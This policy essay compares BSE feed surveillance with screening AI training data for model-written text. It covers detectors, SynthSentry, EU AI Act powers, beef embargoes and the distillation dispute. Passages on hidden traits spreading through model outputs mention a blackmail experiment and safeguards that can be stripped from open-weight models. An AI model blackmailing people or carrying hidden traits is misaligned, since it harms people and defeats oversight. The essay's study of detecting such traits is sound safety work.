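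A newer test detects a stretch of DNA found in cattle, sheep, goats and some deer by copying it until there is enough to measure. It can distinguish ruminant material from pig or chicken, but not cattle meal from milk powder, which is legal in feed. Mills use small amounts of milk powder to stop mineral supplements from caking, and it need not be listed on the label. One proposed solution was to ignore weak results, but Ricci and colleagues estimated that raising the cutoff from 10 copies of the DNA to 100 would reduce the detection of feed containing ruminant material by about 47%, and raising it to 300 would reduce detection by about 79%. They recommended testing pig and poultry protein before mills mix it into feed, when it is still undiluted and contains no milk.

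Even a perfect test fails if the sample misses the contaminated part of the load. EU countries test about 25,000 samples a year, each weighing roughly 500 grams. That comes to 12.5 tonnes out of 155 million tonnes of manufactured feed, or one gram in every 12 tonnes. Banned meal that gets in after cooking tends to stay in lumps. If all the banned meal in a ten-tonne load were in one ten-kilogram pocket, an inspector who took 20 scoops at random would have about a 2% chance of hitting it. In 2016, only 12 of 22,898 samples contained banned animal protein. This makes widespread contamination unlikely but is weak evidence against rare lumps, and Ricci and colleagues consider the overall sensitivity of feed testing "extremely low".

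### Testing cattle and auditing the inspectors

Laboratories also test the brainstems of dead cattle. Most rapid tests approved in the EU use an enzyme that digests the normal form of the prion protein but leaves the misfolded form, which antibodies then detect, according to *Conventional and State-of-the-Art Detection Methods of Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE)*. Laboratories can get the result within 24 hours.

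A negative result doesn't prove that an animal was uninfected, because the tests miss early infections. *Relationship between clinical signs and postmortem test status in cattle experimentally infected* describes cattle that researchers had infected by mouth but that the usual postmortem tests did not confirm as infected. Later experiments in mice showed that brain tissue from some of these cattle was infectious.

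Brain tests show whether a feed ban is working, but only years after the cattle ate the feed. The most recent results are good. *The European Union summary report on surveillance* (Nonno, Ru and colleagues, 2025) records 980,624 cattle tested in the EU and Northern Ireland in 2024. Three had BSE, and all three cases were of types that seem to arise spontaneously.

The European Commission also sends auditors to check the national authorities that inspect mills, farms and laboratories. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed 54 of their reports, covering 2001 to 2015, for *Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) cases born after the total feed ban*. Most countries made a reasonable effort and corrected their early mistakes, but some of those mistakes were serious. In one country, about 4% of samples in 2001 still contained animal protein. In another, laboratories took up to six weeks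 to report results, long enough for cattle to eat the feed. Auditors also found laboratories using tests that were not sensitive enough and authorities that had no proof that anyone had recalled contaminated feed. Testing more feed samples would not have revealed most of these faults, because they were in the testing system.

### Sixty cases after the total ban

EFSA reviewed the audits as part of an investigation into 60 cattle in 11 countries. All had developed BSE of the epidemic type or an unknown type, although they were born after the EU's ban on animal protein in farm feed took effect in their countries. In 2016 EFSA asked each country what its investigators had found, then sorted the answers by possible source of infection.

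| Possible source | Evidence against it | Investigators could not rule it out | Too little information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought-in concentrated feed | 1 | 59 | 0 |
| Milk replacer for calves | 21 | 7 | 32 |
| Feed meant for other animals on the farm | 32 | 5 | 23 |
| Infection from the mother | 26 | 6 | 28 |
| Earlier BSE on the farm | 32 | 13 | 15 |

The top row is weaker evidence against feed manufacturers than it looks, because many healthy cattle also eat bought-in feed and EFSA had no healthy animals to compare with these 60. Farmers often had to remember what a calf had eaten years earlier. Only one animal, a British beef cow born in 2002, had apparently eaten nothing but home-grown feed, and EFSA did not trust the records enough to rule out feed completely.

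Other studies gave better evidence. One compared 164 British cattle that caught BSE after the stricter ban of 1996 with 499 that did not. Cattle that ate feed mixed on the farm had about 2.6 times the odds of having BSE, perhaps because farmers checked their ingredients less carefully than mills did. Researchers also found that infections across the EU fell by about a third with each later year of birth. Adding a constant number of spontaneous cases to their model did not improve its fit, which suggests that the disease was fading as old sources of infection disappeared.

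The test results support the same conclusion. The 11 countries tested 97.5 million cattle between 2001 and 2015, or about 1.6 million for each of the 60 cases. At that rate, the other 17 EU countries should have found about ten cases among the 16.3 million cattle they tested, but they found none. A disease that arose spontaneously would probably be spread more evenly.

EFSA concluded that contaminated feed was the most likely source, but that nobody could prove it for any single animal. The feed might have been imported or left in a bin since before the ban. EFSA also judged that feed sampling had limited sensitivity to low levels of contamination. It put the number of samples at about 100,000 a year, four times the figure Ricci and colleagues gave a year later. No EU body collects the results centrally, so the true number is hard to establish.

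### How software recognises model-written text

The simplest text detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) explains that models tend to choose more probable words than people do, so a high average probability suggests that a model wrote the text. Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero learn from examples instead. Pangram's developers train it on human texts alongside closely matching machine-written ones, which helps it learn differences in style rather than subject.

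Leading chatbots can now detect machine-written text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave ten models more than 36,000 documents and asked who had written each one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One member of the research team works for Pangram. Texts that a model had rewritten or polished for a person were harder to recognise, and on a smaller sample the best model caught only 81% of them.

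*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reported an earlier test in which Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 machine-written ones. But a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still have about a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them.

Detectors can do much worse when a new model comes out. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on the rewrites and set them to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models usually caught more than 85% of the next model's rewrites, but they caught only 26.6% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, two models whose vocabulary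 differed most from their predecessors'.

Training on all 23 versions did not solve the problem. Running 23 separate detectors side by side caught nearly all the AI text but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. One combined detector kept false flags below 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. These results look worse than those of Desai and colleagues partly because abstracts are short, the models were rewriting human work, and Nakajima and Mizuno used an older version of Pangram.

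Nobody knows how much machine-written text a detector misses outside the laboratory, because the true author of each text is unknown. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) makes this point about university applications. It also reports that GPTZero's rate of false flags rises about tenfold if the user counts its "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as signs of AI. A developer who counted those verdicts to catch edited text would therefore discard many more human-written pages.

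Bestvater and colleagues, whose Pew study estimated the AI-written share of the web, warn against treating a detector's result for a single page as definitive. They ran 62,370 pages through two versions of Pangram, which agreed on 96% of them. But because most of the pages were human-written, two detectors that flagged pages at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 90%, by Pew's own measure of agreement. The free version that Pew mainly used also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT as AI-written.

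Totals are more reliable because a researcher can correct them for known errors. If a detector catches 90% of machine-written pages, wrongly flags 1% of human ones and flags 9.9% of a collection, the true share is

(0.099 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.10,

or 10%. The correction can't say which pages those are. It also fails if the detection rate is wrong. If the detector really catches only half the machine-written pages, it will flag 5.9% of the collection, and the same formula will give 5.5% instead of 10%.

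### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer uses this detector to filter a million web pages, 10% of which were written by models. The filter removes 90,000 of the 100,000 machine-written pages, but it also removes 9,000 of the 900,000 human-written pages. That leaves 901,000 pages, of which 10,000, or about 1.1%, are machine-written.

The result depends heavily on the starting share and on whether the detector can identify text from the models involved. The table uses a fixed false-positive rate of 1%.

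| Starting collection | Machine-written pages caught | Machine-written pages left | Human pages discarded | Machine-written share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million pages, 10% machine-written | 90% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1.1% |
| A million pages, 35% machine-written | 90% | 35,000 | 6,500 | 5.2% |
| A million pages, 10% machine-written, all by an unfamiliar model | 3.8% | 96,200 | 9,000 | 9.7% |
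| 10,000 pages in a small language, 90% machine-written | 90% | 900 | 10 | 48% |

The filter in the top row would be well worth using for quality. Under Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, cutting the synthetic share from 10% to 1.1% would reduce the lasting error about 80-fold. Losing 1% of the human pages would matter little if the mistakes were random, but they may not be. *SynthSentry* warns that a filter that measures variety could flag plain language and the writing of non-native speakers as artificial. Small languages would gain less than English even if the detector worked equally well in both.

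Filtering gives weaker protection against hidden traits, since less than 1% of the training data seemed to be enough to pass one on in Google DeepMind's blackmail experiment. The 10,000 missed pages in the example would probably come from many models, which makes it less likely that any one trait would pass on. But if the detector fails on one popular new model, most of the pages it misses could come from that model.

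Checking every page can also be expensive. At the list prices that Desai and colleagues give, checking 1,000 documents costs about $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. Checking a single Common Crawl scan of 2.74 billion pages would cost about $74 million with GPT-6.1 Sol or $1 billion with Pangram, if the pages were as long as the test documents. Most developers would run a smaller detector themselves and accept more mistakes.

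### Screening a whole dataset

*SynthSentry*, published in September 2026, scores a whole collection of text, or a large piece of one, instead of judging each page. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much the text's predictability varies between three small language models. Machine-written text should have less variety and fewer rare phrases, and its predictability should vary less between the models.

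The software compares these measurements with a sample of text from before AI writing became common. If *f* is the list of three measurements, *μ* their average in the older text and *Σ* a table of how they normally vary together, the score is

*s* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)).

The score measures how far a collection of text is from normal human text, giving less weight to measurements that always vary a lot. A high score means the collection is unusual, which may or may not be because a model wrote part of it.

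The score ranked 36 small test collections almost perfectly by how much artificial text they contained, with a correlation of 0.93. Vocabulary alone did slightly better, at 0.97. But the artificial text consisted of repetitive sentences written by the researchers, so it was much easier to spot than text from a good chatbot.

Setting the threshold for flagging text was difficult. With a simple method, the software wrongly flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples, rather than the expected 5%. Using a separate set of clean text to choose the threshold lowered the rate to between 4% and 7% for every subject. Developers would therefore need older human text of each kind they want to screen, and there may not be enough for some languages and specialist fields.

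The researchers also tested whether removing suspicious text would improve a model. They mixed eight invented facts into a collection that was 70% artificial, removed different amounts of text, and trained a small model on what was left each time. The artificial text hadn't stopped the model from learning the facts, so removing it brought no benefit. When they removed 75% of the collection, they lost some real documents and the model learned fewer of the facts.

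*SynthSentry* has not been compared with ordinary page-by-page detectors, and its tests were very small, so it can't yet support a legal limit on model outputs. Its approach could still help inspectors decide which collections to examine first, much as a positive feed sample leads inspectors to a particular mill.

### Where inspectors could stand

Feed inspectors have to cover a large and scattered industry. In 2005 the European Commission recommended at least ten inspections a year for every 100,000 tonnes of manufactured feed, which would be about 15,500 at recent production levels. Inspectors also have to visit abattoirs, rendering plants, ports and farms.

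The most capable AI models come from far fewer places. Desai and colleagues chose 72 leading models released between July 2024 and November 2026, and only 13 developers had made them. A regulator with a few dozen specialists could inspect all 13 each year if they were all in its jurisdiction. But many are in the United States or China, where European inspectors have no automatic right to enter their offices.

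Inspectors would learn most after a developer has assembled its training data but before it mixes the sources, because the developer still knows which files came from a crawler, which from a data supplier and which from its own models. For the same reason, Ricci and colleagues recommended testing animal protein before it went into feed.

Random sampling also works better on files than on feed. A computer can give every document in the collection an equal chance of being picked, even if the machine-written ones are grouped together. If 0.1% of the documents came from a banned source, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The inspector would still have to recognise it, using the developer's records or a detector.

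Developers can also keep an exact copy of a model's training data, whereas the feed that infected a cow was usually gone years before anyone investigated. A company could still show inspectors a cleaner collection than the one it used. To prevent this, a regulator could require the company to submit a code calculated from the files before training begins. Signed picture records use the same kind of code to reveal any change. Inspectors would also need the training logs, because the code can't prove that the company used those files and no others.

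Inspecting the largest developers would miss the thousands of people and companies that adapt downloaded models. These adapters resemble the farmers who mixed their own feed, and a regulator could reach most of them only through the companies that supply their models and data.

### What the EU's AI Office can check

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has been able to enforce the EU's rules on them since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, the office may check whether a provider has filled in its public summary of training data correctly and ask for corrections. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

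The Commission has ruled out checking the data work by work, or checking whether a provider used a specific piece of content. Checking every document would be impossible, since a training set may contain billions, but ruling out these checks limits what the AI Office can do about model outputs in the data. The Office could ask a provider to correct a summary that left out a teacher model, but it would not search the training data for a particular set of tainted answers as part of this check.

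Other provisions of the AI Act give the Commission wider powers. It can demand documents from a provider and, if they are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model itself, including through access to its source code. It can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate serious risks. But the Act does not limit training on model outputs, so an inspector who found a large amount of synthetic data would have found a breach only if the provider had failed to disclose it properly.

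### Testing the finished model

A regulator could test the model instead of its training data. This would catch a known fault whether it came from the web, a data supplier or the company's own older model, and the company would not have to reveal its data. Brain tests on cattle have a similar advantage over feed tests because they detect the disease however the animal caught it. Model tests can also produce results before release, whereas the 60 cattle that EFSA studied had a median age of five and a half years when their BSE was detected.

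The main weakness of testing models is that testers have to know what to look for. A laboratory can test every cow for the same misfolded protein, but a model might have picked up any of countless traits, some of which appear only under particular instructions. Data attribution mostly has the same limit.

A model's writing style may suggest where its training data came from. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the right developer for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The chatbots they tested did much worse with other companies' models. They usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for OpenAI's. Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation may be the reason. A similar style doesn't prove distillation, because a model can also pick up another's habits from the open web, but it would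 give inspectors a good reason to ask for the developer's records.

Regulators could also borrow a method from BSE research. When ordinary tests could not settle whether cattle were infected, scientists gave some of the tissue to mice and waited to see whether the mice fell ill. An inspector could train a small model on a sample of the suspect data, train an identical one on clean data, and compare their behaviour. Both models would need the same base as the model that generated the data, since hidden traits pass most reliably between copies of the same model. But the inspector could still miss a trait that appears only with more data, or one that nobody thought to test for.

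## Embargoes, risk status and disputes between countries

A government can inspect its own mills and abattoirs, but it has to trust most of another country's controls. When BSE appeared abroad, many governments banned foreign beef, and some kept their bans for years. Buyers of AI models also depend on controls they can't inspect, and the leading developers are mostly in the United States and China.

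### The ban on British beef

On 20 March 1996 the British government's scientific advisers said that BSE was the most likely cause of ten cases of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), all in people under 42. A week later the European Commission banned Britain from exporting live cattle, beef, cattle semen and embryos, or meat and bone meal (MBM) to any country. It called the ban a temporary emergency measure, required a progress report every two weeks and promised a review.

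Britain challenged the ban in May 1996, and the European Court of Justice rejected the challenge in *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998). Britain argued that BSE was already ten years old, that cases were falling, and that the Commission really wanted to calm shoppers and protect the beef market. The Court replied that the advisers' statement had changed what people knew about the risk to humans. It held that regulators may act before they know how serious a health risk is, and it found no evidence that the Commission's main purpose was economic.

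Britain also argued that a quarantine suits an airborne disease with a short incubation period, such as foot-and-mouth, but not one that spreads through feed. This was partly right, since an export ban could not prevent infections on British farms. But the ban did keep possibly infected animals and beef out of other countries while scientists studied the danger.

Britain then proposed narrower rules, such as allowing exports of beef from cattle under 30 months old or from herds that had never had BSE. These proposals failed largely because of poor records and enforcement. Britain had not yet introduced cattle passports, so nobody could be sure that a calf's mother was healthy. The Commission told the Court that officials had failed to trace more than 11,000 BSE cases to their herd of origin. The Court also cited failures that vets had found in abattoirs. With better records, Britain would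 have had a much stronger case for exporting its safest beef.

Exports to countries outside the EU made up only about 5% of British beef production, according to the Commission. The Court let the ban cover them too, because beef sold to those countries could have returned to the EU in another form or under another label.

### Reopening the market, and France's refusal

The EU let exports resume once Britain could prove where its beef came from. Northern Ireland, which already had a computerised cattle register, began exporting beef from certified herds in June 1998. A second scheme, open to the whole United Kingdom, started on 1 August 1999 and certified individual animals. Each animal had to be between six and 30 months old at slaughter and have a record of every movement since birth. Its mother had to have survived at least six months after the birth without developing BSE. Only abattoirs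 that handled no other cattle could take part.

France kept its ban. Its food safety agency warned that cattle might catch BSE by some unknown route and that the tracing system might not work. The EU's scientific committee considered these objections and saw no reason to change its advice, since British cases were still declining. The Commission then took France to court.

In *Commission v France* (2001), the European Court of Justice ruled partly against France. It found that France had broken EU law by refusing correctly labelled British beef after 30 December 1999. It dismissed the rest of the case, which concerned British beef that a company in another EU country had cut, processed or repackaged. The export scheme depended on tracing beef as far as the shop, but EU law did not fully require this until September 2000, and most governments had declined to put a special mark on British beef.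 The Court made the Commission pay a third of the costs because the rules had been so unclear.

France lifted its ban in October 2002, and the EU removed the last special restrictions on British beef in 2006.

### One cow in Washington State

In December 2003 American officials found BSE in a dairy cow in Washington State that had come from Canada. Nearly every country that bought American beef stopped, and exports fell by more than 80% in 2004, according to Vandeveer (2007) in *Livestock and Meat Trade*. Canada and Mexico soon started buying again, but Japan and South Korea did not.

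The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Global Beef Trade* (2008) puts the lost exports at $11.0 billion between 2004 and 2007, of which Japan and South Korea accounted for about 86%. The loss to the industry was smaller, at $1.5 billion to $2.7 billion a year, because Americans ate some of the beef that exporters could not sell abroad.

| Importer | Beef | Closed | First reopened | Main condition |
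|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | British, outside Northern Ireland | March 1996 | August 1999 | Traced cattle aged 6 to 30 months |
| United States | Canadian | May 2003 | September 2003 | Cattle under 30 months |
| Japan | American | December 2003 | December 2005 | Cattle aged 20 months or less |
| South Korea | American | December 2003 | September 2006 | Boneless beef, cattle under 30 months |
| South Korea | Canadian | May 2003 | January 2012 | Cattle under 30 months |

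Countries often reopened their markets only partially. When South Korea reopened, it rejected the first three shipments of American beef because inspectors found bone fragments. Importers also disagreed about which tissues were dangerous and what age of animal was safe, so American abattoirs had to sort carcasses differently for each market. Many of these differences had little to do with the science of BSE, which was the same everywhere.

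The cost of a single case also gave exporting countries a reason not to search too thoroughly for the disease. An American company, Creekstone Farms, wanted to test all its cattle to win back Japanese customers. The US agriculture department refused to allow it, and an appeal court upheld the refusal in 2008. The department had a fair scientific argument, because the test misses early infections and is of little use in young cattle. But larger meat companies also feared they would have to pay for the same tests.

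### What trade law demands

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may restrict imports to protect health, but the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994) sets conditions. A government must have scientific evidence and assess the risk. It must not discriminate unfairly between countries or use health as an excuse to protect its own farmers, and it must not restrict trade more than it needs to. A measure breaks this last condition only if a practical alternative would protect people or animals equally well and restrict trade significantly less.

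Under the agreement, a government that follows the relevant international standard is presumed to be acting lawfully. A government can choose a stricter rule if a scientific justification or a risk assessment supports it.

If the evidence is insufficient, a government can act provisionally on what it knows. It must then seek better evidence and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time", which the agreement does not define. The EU's 1996 ban fits this description well, because the evidence was new and the Commission began to reopen the market as Britain improved its controls. South Korea's ban on Canadian beef, which had lasted six years by 2009, is harder to call provisional.

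Canada complained to the WTO that April. It challenged both the original ban and a 2008 law that required the South Korean parliament to approve the conditions for lifting the ban, according to the US trade representative's case summary, *Measures Affecting Importation of Bovine Meat and Meat Products from Canada*. South Korea had passed that law after huge street protests against American beef. Canada's trade minister said the ban was "not based on international standards or on science", according to The Korea Times' *WTO Creates Panel Over Korea-Canada Beef Dispute* (2009).

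The WTO never ruled on the dispute. Canada and South Korea reached a deal in June 2011, and the South Korean parliament approved beef from Canadian cattle under 30 months old that December. More than 30 shipments had cleared customs by June 2012, according to the Government of Canada's *Harper Government Takes Steps to End WTO Challenge on South Korea's Ban* (2012). Farmtario's *Canada formally drops WTO beef dispute with Korea* reports that Canada could have revived the case within 12 months if South Korea had broken the agreement, but chose to end the case early.

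Canada's complaint put pressure on South Korea to justify its ban under trade law and probably helped Canada to get a deal. But Canadian farmers waited nearly nine years between the ban and the first new shipments.

### How countries earn a risk status

The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), formerly known as the OIE, sets the international standard for BSE. It puts countries, or zones within them, into three groups:

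- **Negligible risk:** the government has shown that, for at least eight years, BSE was very unlikely to be passing from cattle to cattle through feed. It also has to run a surveillance programme and make farmers and vets report suspected cases.
- **Controlled risk:** the country meets the same conditions but has not yet done so for eight years.
- **Undetermined risk:** the country has not shown that it belongs in either of the other groups.

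A country that has had BSE can still reach negligible risk status. Under rules that WOAH revised in 2023, cases in cattle born more than eight years ago do not count against it. If a younger animal has the epidemic type of the disease, the government must show that it has dealt with any source of infection it finds and that the risk of further spread is still negligible. This gives governments less reason to hide a case than they had in 2003.

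The United Kingdom applied in August 2024 for negligible BSE risk status in two zones, one covering England and Wales and the other Scotland (WOAH, 2025). Northern Ireland already had that status. WOAH granted both requests in 2025, nearly four decades after vets found the first case of BSE (Konold, 2025). Because the zones are separate, a new case in Scotland need not affect farmers in England.

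The new status did not open any market automatically. WOAH cannot make countries follow its standards, and Japan and South Korea kept stricter rules after WOAH classed the United States as controlled risk in 2007. But importing countries often use its categories in their own laws. EU law, for example, allows the Commission to reassess a country when WOAH changes its category, and the European Commission (2025) took up Great Britain's status in a decision that November. The UK government presented the change mainly as a chance to sell more beef abroad.

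WOAH relies heavily on governments' own declarations. Members must reconfirm their status every year. However, WOAH's *Recognition of the Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy Risk Status of Members* (2026), a draft resolution listing the approved countries, disclaims responsibility for false declarations. An importer that doubts a declaration has to send its own inspectors or demand better records.

Australia took the second approach with American beef. Since 2019 it had accepted beef from cattle born and raised in the United States, but not from cattle born in Canada or Mexico and slaughtered in American abattoirs. It lifted that restriction in July 2025, after the United States had improved its tracing of cattle from those countries and while the American government was threatening Australia with tariffs. Australian ministers said the decision rested on science alone, while opposition politicians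 suspected a trade concession. Both could be partly right, because better tracing may have justified the decision and the tariff threat may have sped it up.

### Giving AI models a status

No organisation gives countries or AI developers a comparable status for how they train their models. Companies can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the certificate covers their general procedures, not whether they trained on other models' outputs or which models those were.

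Giving whole countries a risk status would make little sense for AI. Cattle in one country eat feed from the same mills and come under the same inspectors, whereas two AI companies in the same city may train their models in completely different ways. The beef schemes suggest certifying smaller units. Northern Ireland certified herds, which is like certifying a developer, and the later British scheme certified single animals, which is like certifying a model. Certifying each model seems better, since a developer might use a well-tested teacher model for one product and a faulty one for the next.

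A model's certificate could name its base model and teacher models and give the results of their safety tests. The EU's public summary of training data already covers part of this. Anyone who adapted the model would have to add their changes to the record, as farmers do when they sell a cow.

WOAH's "undetermined" category would be especially useful. A country that supplies no evidence goes into that category by default, so an importer can treat it with caution without proving that it has BSE. A hospital or bank could likewise refuse any model without a record of its training, even if nobody had found a fault in the model. Many small developers could not afford the tests, so it would be fairer to demand certificates only for high-risk uses.

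Certification would also need a rule for developers who find a fault in their own model. If they lost their certificate as soon as they reported a hidden trait, many would keep quiet or stop testing. A better rule would follow WOAH's current approach and let a developer keep its certificate if it found the source of the trait, warned others who had used the same data and showed that it had fixed the problem.

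### Models that cross borders as files

An embargo on beef works because beef has to pass through a port. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A buyer with an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second can download it in a little over two hours without going through customs, then make as many copies as they like.

Governments have more control over models that run only on the developer's computers. They can forbid local companies to pay for the service or tell internet providers to block it. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without contacting the developer again. A ban can stop a bank or hospital from using such a model openly, but it can't recall copies people already have.

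In a November 2026 joint report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks. The committees' chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because someone can adapt and rename a model and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

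France had a similar problem with British beef that other EU countries had cut and repackaged. The Court let France object to that beef because the label might have been lost, but not to beef that was still labelled. The same distinction would suit AI. A government could accept foreign models with a complete record and restrict those whose history nobody can establish, along with domestic products built on them.

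The EU is in the best position to try this, because the AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A Chinese or American developer has to publish the same summary of training data as a French one, even if it gives the model away. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model that breaks the rules, but it could not easily stop a developer outside the EU from training a new model on the withdrawn model's outputs and selling it in Europe. The AI Act does not forbid such training, though the new model's summary might list the withdrawn model as a source.

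Trade agreements may also limit what inspectors can see. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each government from demanding another country's source code, the instructions programmers write, as a condition for selling software. Regulators can still require access for a specific investigation or inspection, such as when they suspect a model is faulty, but they might not be able to demand the code for every imported model in advance.

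It is less clear whether such clauses protect a model's weights or its training data, neither of which is source code in the ordinary sense. A regulator checking whether training data contains model outputs needs the data and its records much more than the code. Governments could avoid the dispute by stating in future agreements whether these clauses cover weights and training data.

The WTO's agreement on food safety would not apply to a restriction on AI models, because it covers only risks to people, animals and plants from things like food, pests and disease. Other WTO rules might apply, but that depends on whether a downloaded model counts as a good or a service, and governments have not settled this. A government could also claim an exception for national security. A country that restricts imports of AI models therefore faces much weaker pressure than South Korea did to give scientific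 reasons and review its decision.

### The dispute over distillation

The main international dispute about training on model outputs is over who may profit from them. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is about 300 times the number of examples the Stanford researchers used to make Alpaca.

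The argument intensified that summer when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) says the release brought a year of unresolved policy arguments to a head. Chatbots usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's in tests by Desai and colleagues, which suggests distillation but does not prove it.

Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic reported further large-scale copying attempts in October and changed its service to make copying harder. For example, it stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a method that could extract the model's reasoning. Zhou adds that the US government had not by then put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist because of distillation, and had no general policy on the practice. The blacklist would do little to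 keep Chinese models out of the United States, because it mainly restricts what American companies can sell to the firms on it.

Congress has made stronger accusations. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fake accounts and networks of intermediaries to harvest the outputs of American models. It concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken this way. A separate report by the Select Committee accuses China of using smuggling and "industrial-scale fraud" to acquire advanced chips and AI, according to ChinaTechNews in *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026).

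DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model. The company said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. The reply shows how hard it is to tell from a finished model whether it learned from another company's models, though it does not address the later accusations about fake accounts.

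The joint House report also criticises three American companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They had used the models for customer service, programming and tracking inventory. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that none of them immediately responded to a request for comment. All three had given the committees information during the investigation.

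The strongest evidence for fraud would be the account records held by American AI companies. Those companies compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders cannot check the full case because part of the House report is classified. But the companies have a clear interest in finding out who is copying them and can see patterns of use that nobody else can.

### Safety grounds and commercial grounds

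The House report mixes several complaints that would justify different rules. One way to separate them is to ask whether the same concern would apply to a similar domestic product, a test also used in trade law on beef.

| Complaint about Chinese models | Main ground | Would it apply to an American model? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers harvested a rival's outputs through fake accounts | Commercial | Yes, if an American rival did the same |
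| State support keeps prices low and makes customers dependent | Commercial and strategic | Mostly not |
| Users can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model with strong hacking abilities | Safety | Yes, if anyone can download it |
| Models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss | Safety | Yes |
| People can rename a model and hide its origin | Both | Yes, if anyone can download it |

The third complaint has serious evidence behind it. In September 2026 an American AI company reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu could build complete tools for breaking into computers. It was about as good at this as a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But the danger comes from making such a model freely available, and would be just as great if an American company had released it.

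The complaint about harvested outputs is different because it concerns fraud and breach of contract, which harm the company whose model someone copies but do not make the copy unsafe. American companies argue that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. That is a good reason to test the copy, but a developer who paid for every answer could produce an equally unsafe model.

Some proposals also promote American products. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the investigation asked whether American firms had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill Congress advanced in September would encourage the use of American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.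 A government may have good reasons to support its own industry, but its safety warnings are less convincing when it promotes a competing product alongside them.

Distillation across borders creates a safety problem that the commercial dispute tends to hide. If Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, they may pick up those models' faults along with their abilities. American companies then build products on the Chinese models, and the products' outputs can end up in the next round of American training data. A hidden trait could in theory pass through all these steps, though it would probably weaken on the way. A developer who had used fake accounts would be unlikely to name the teacher model in a public summary, so investigators would have trouble tracing the trait to its source.

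The House report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This ban would keep out some models with real faults, but it would not cover an American model that learned the same faults from a Chinese one, as Conmy's Meta model did from Qwen.
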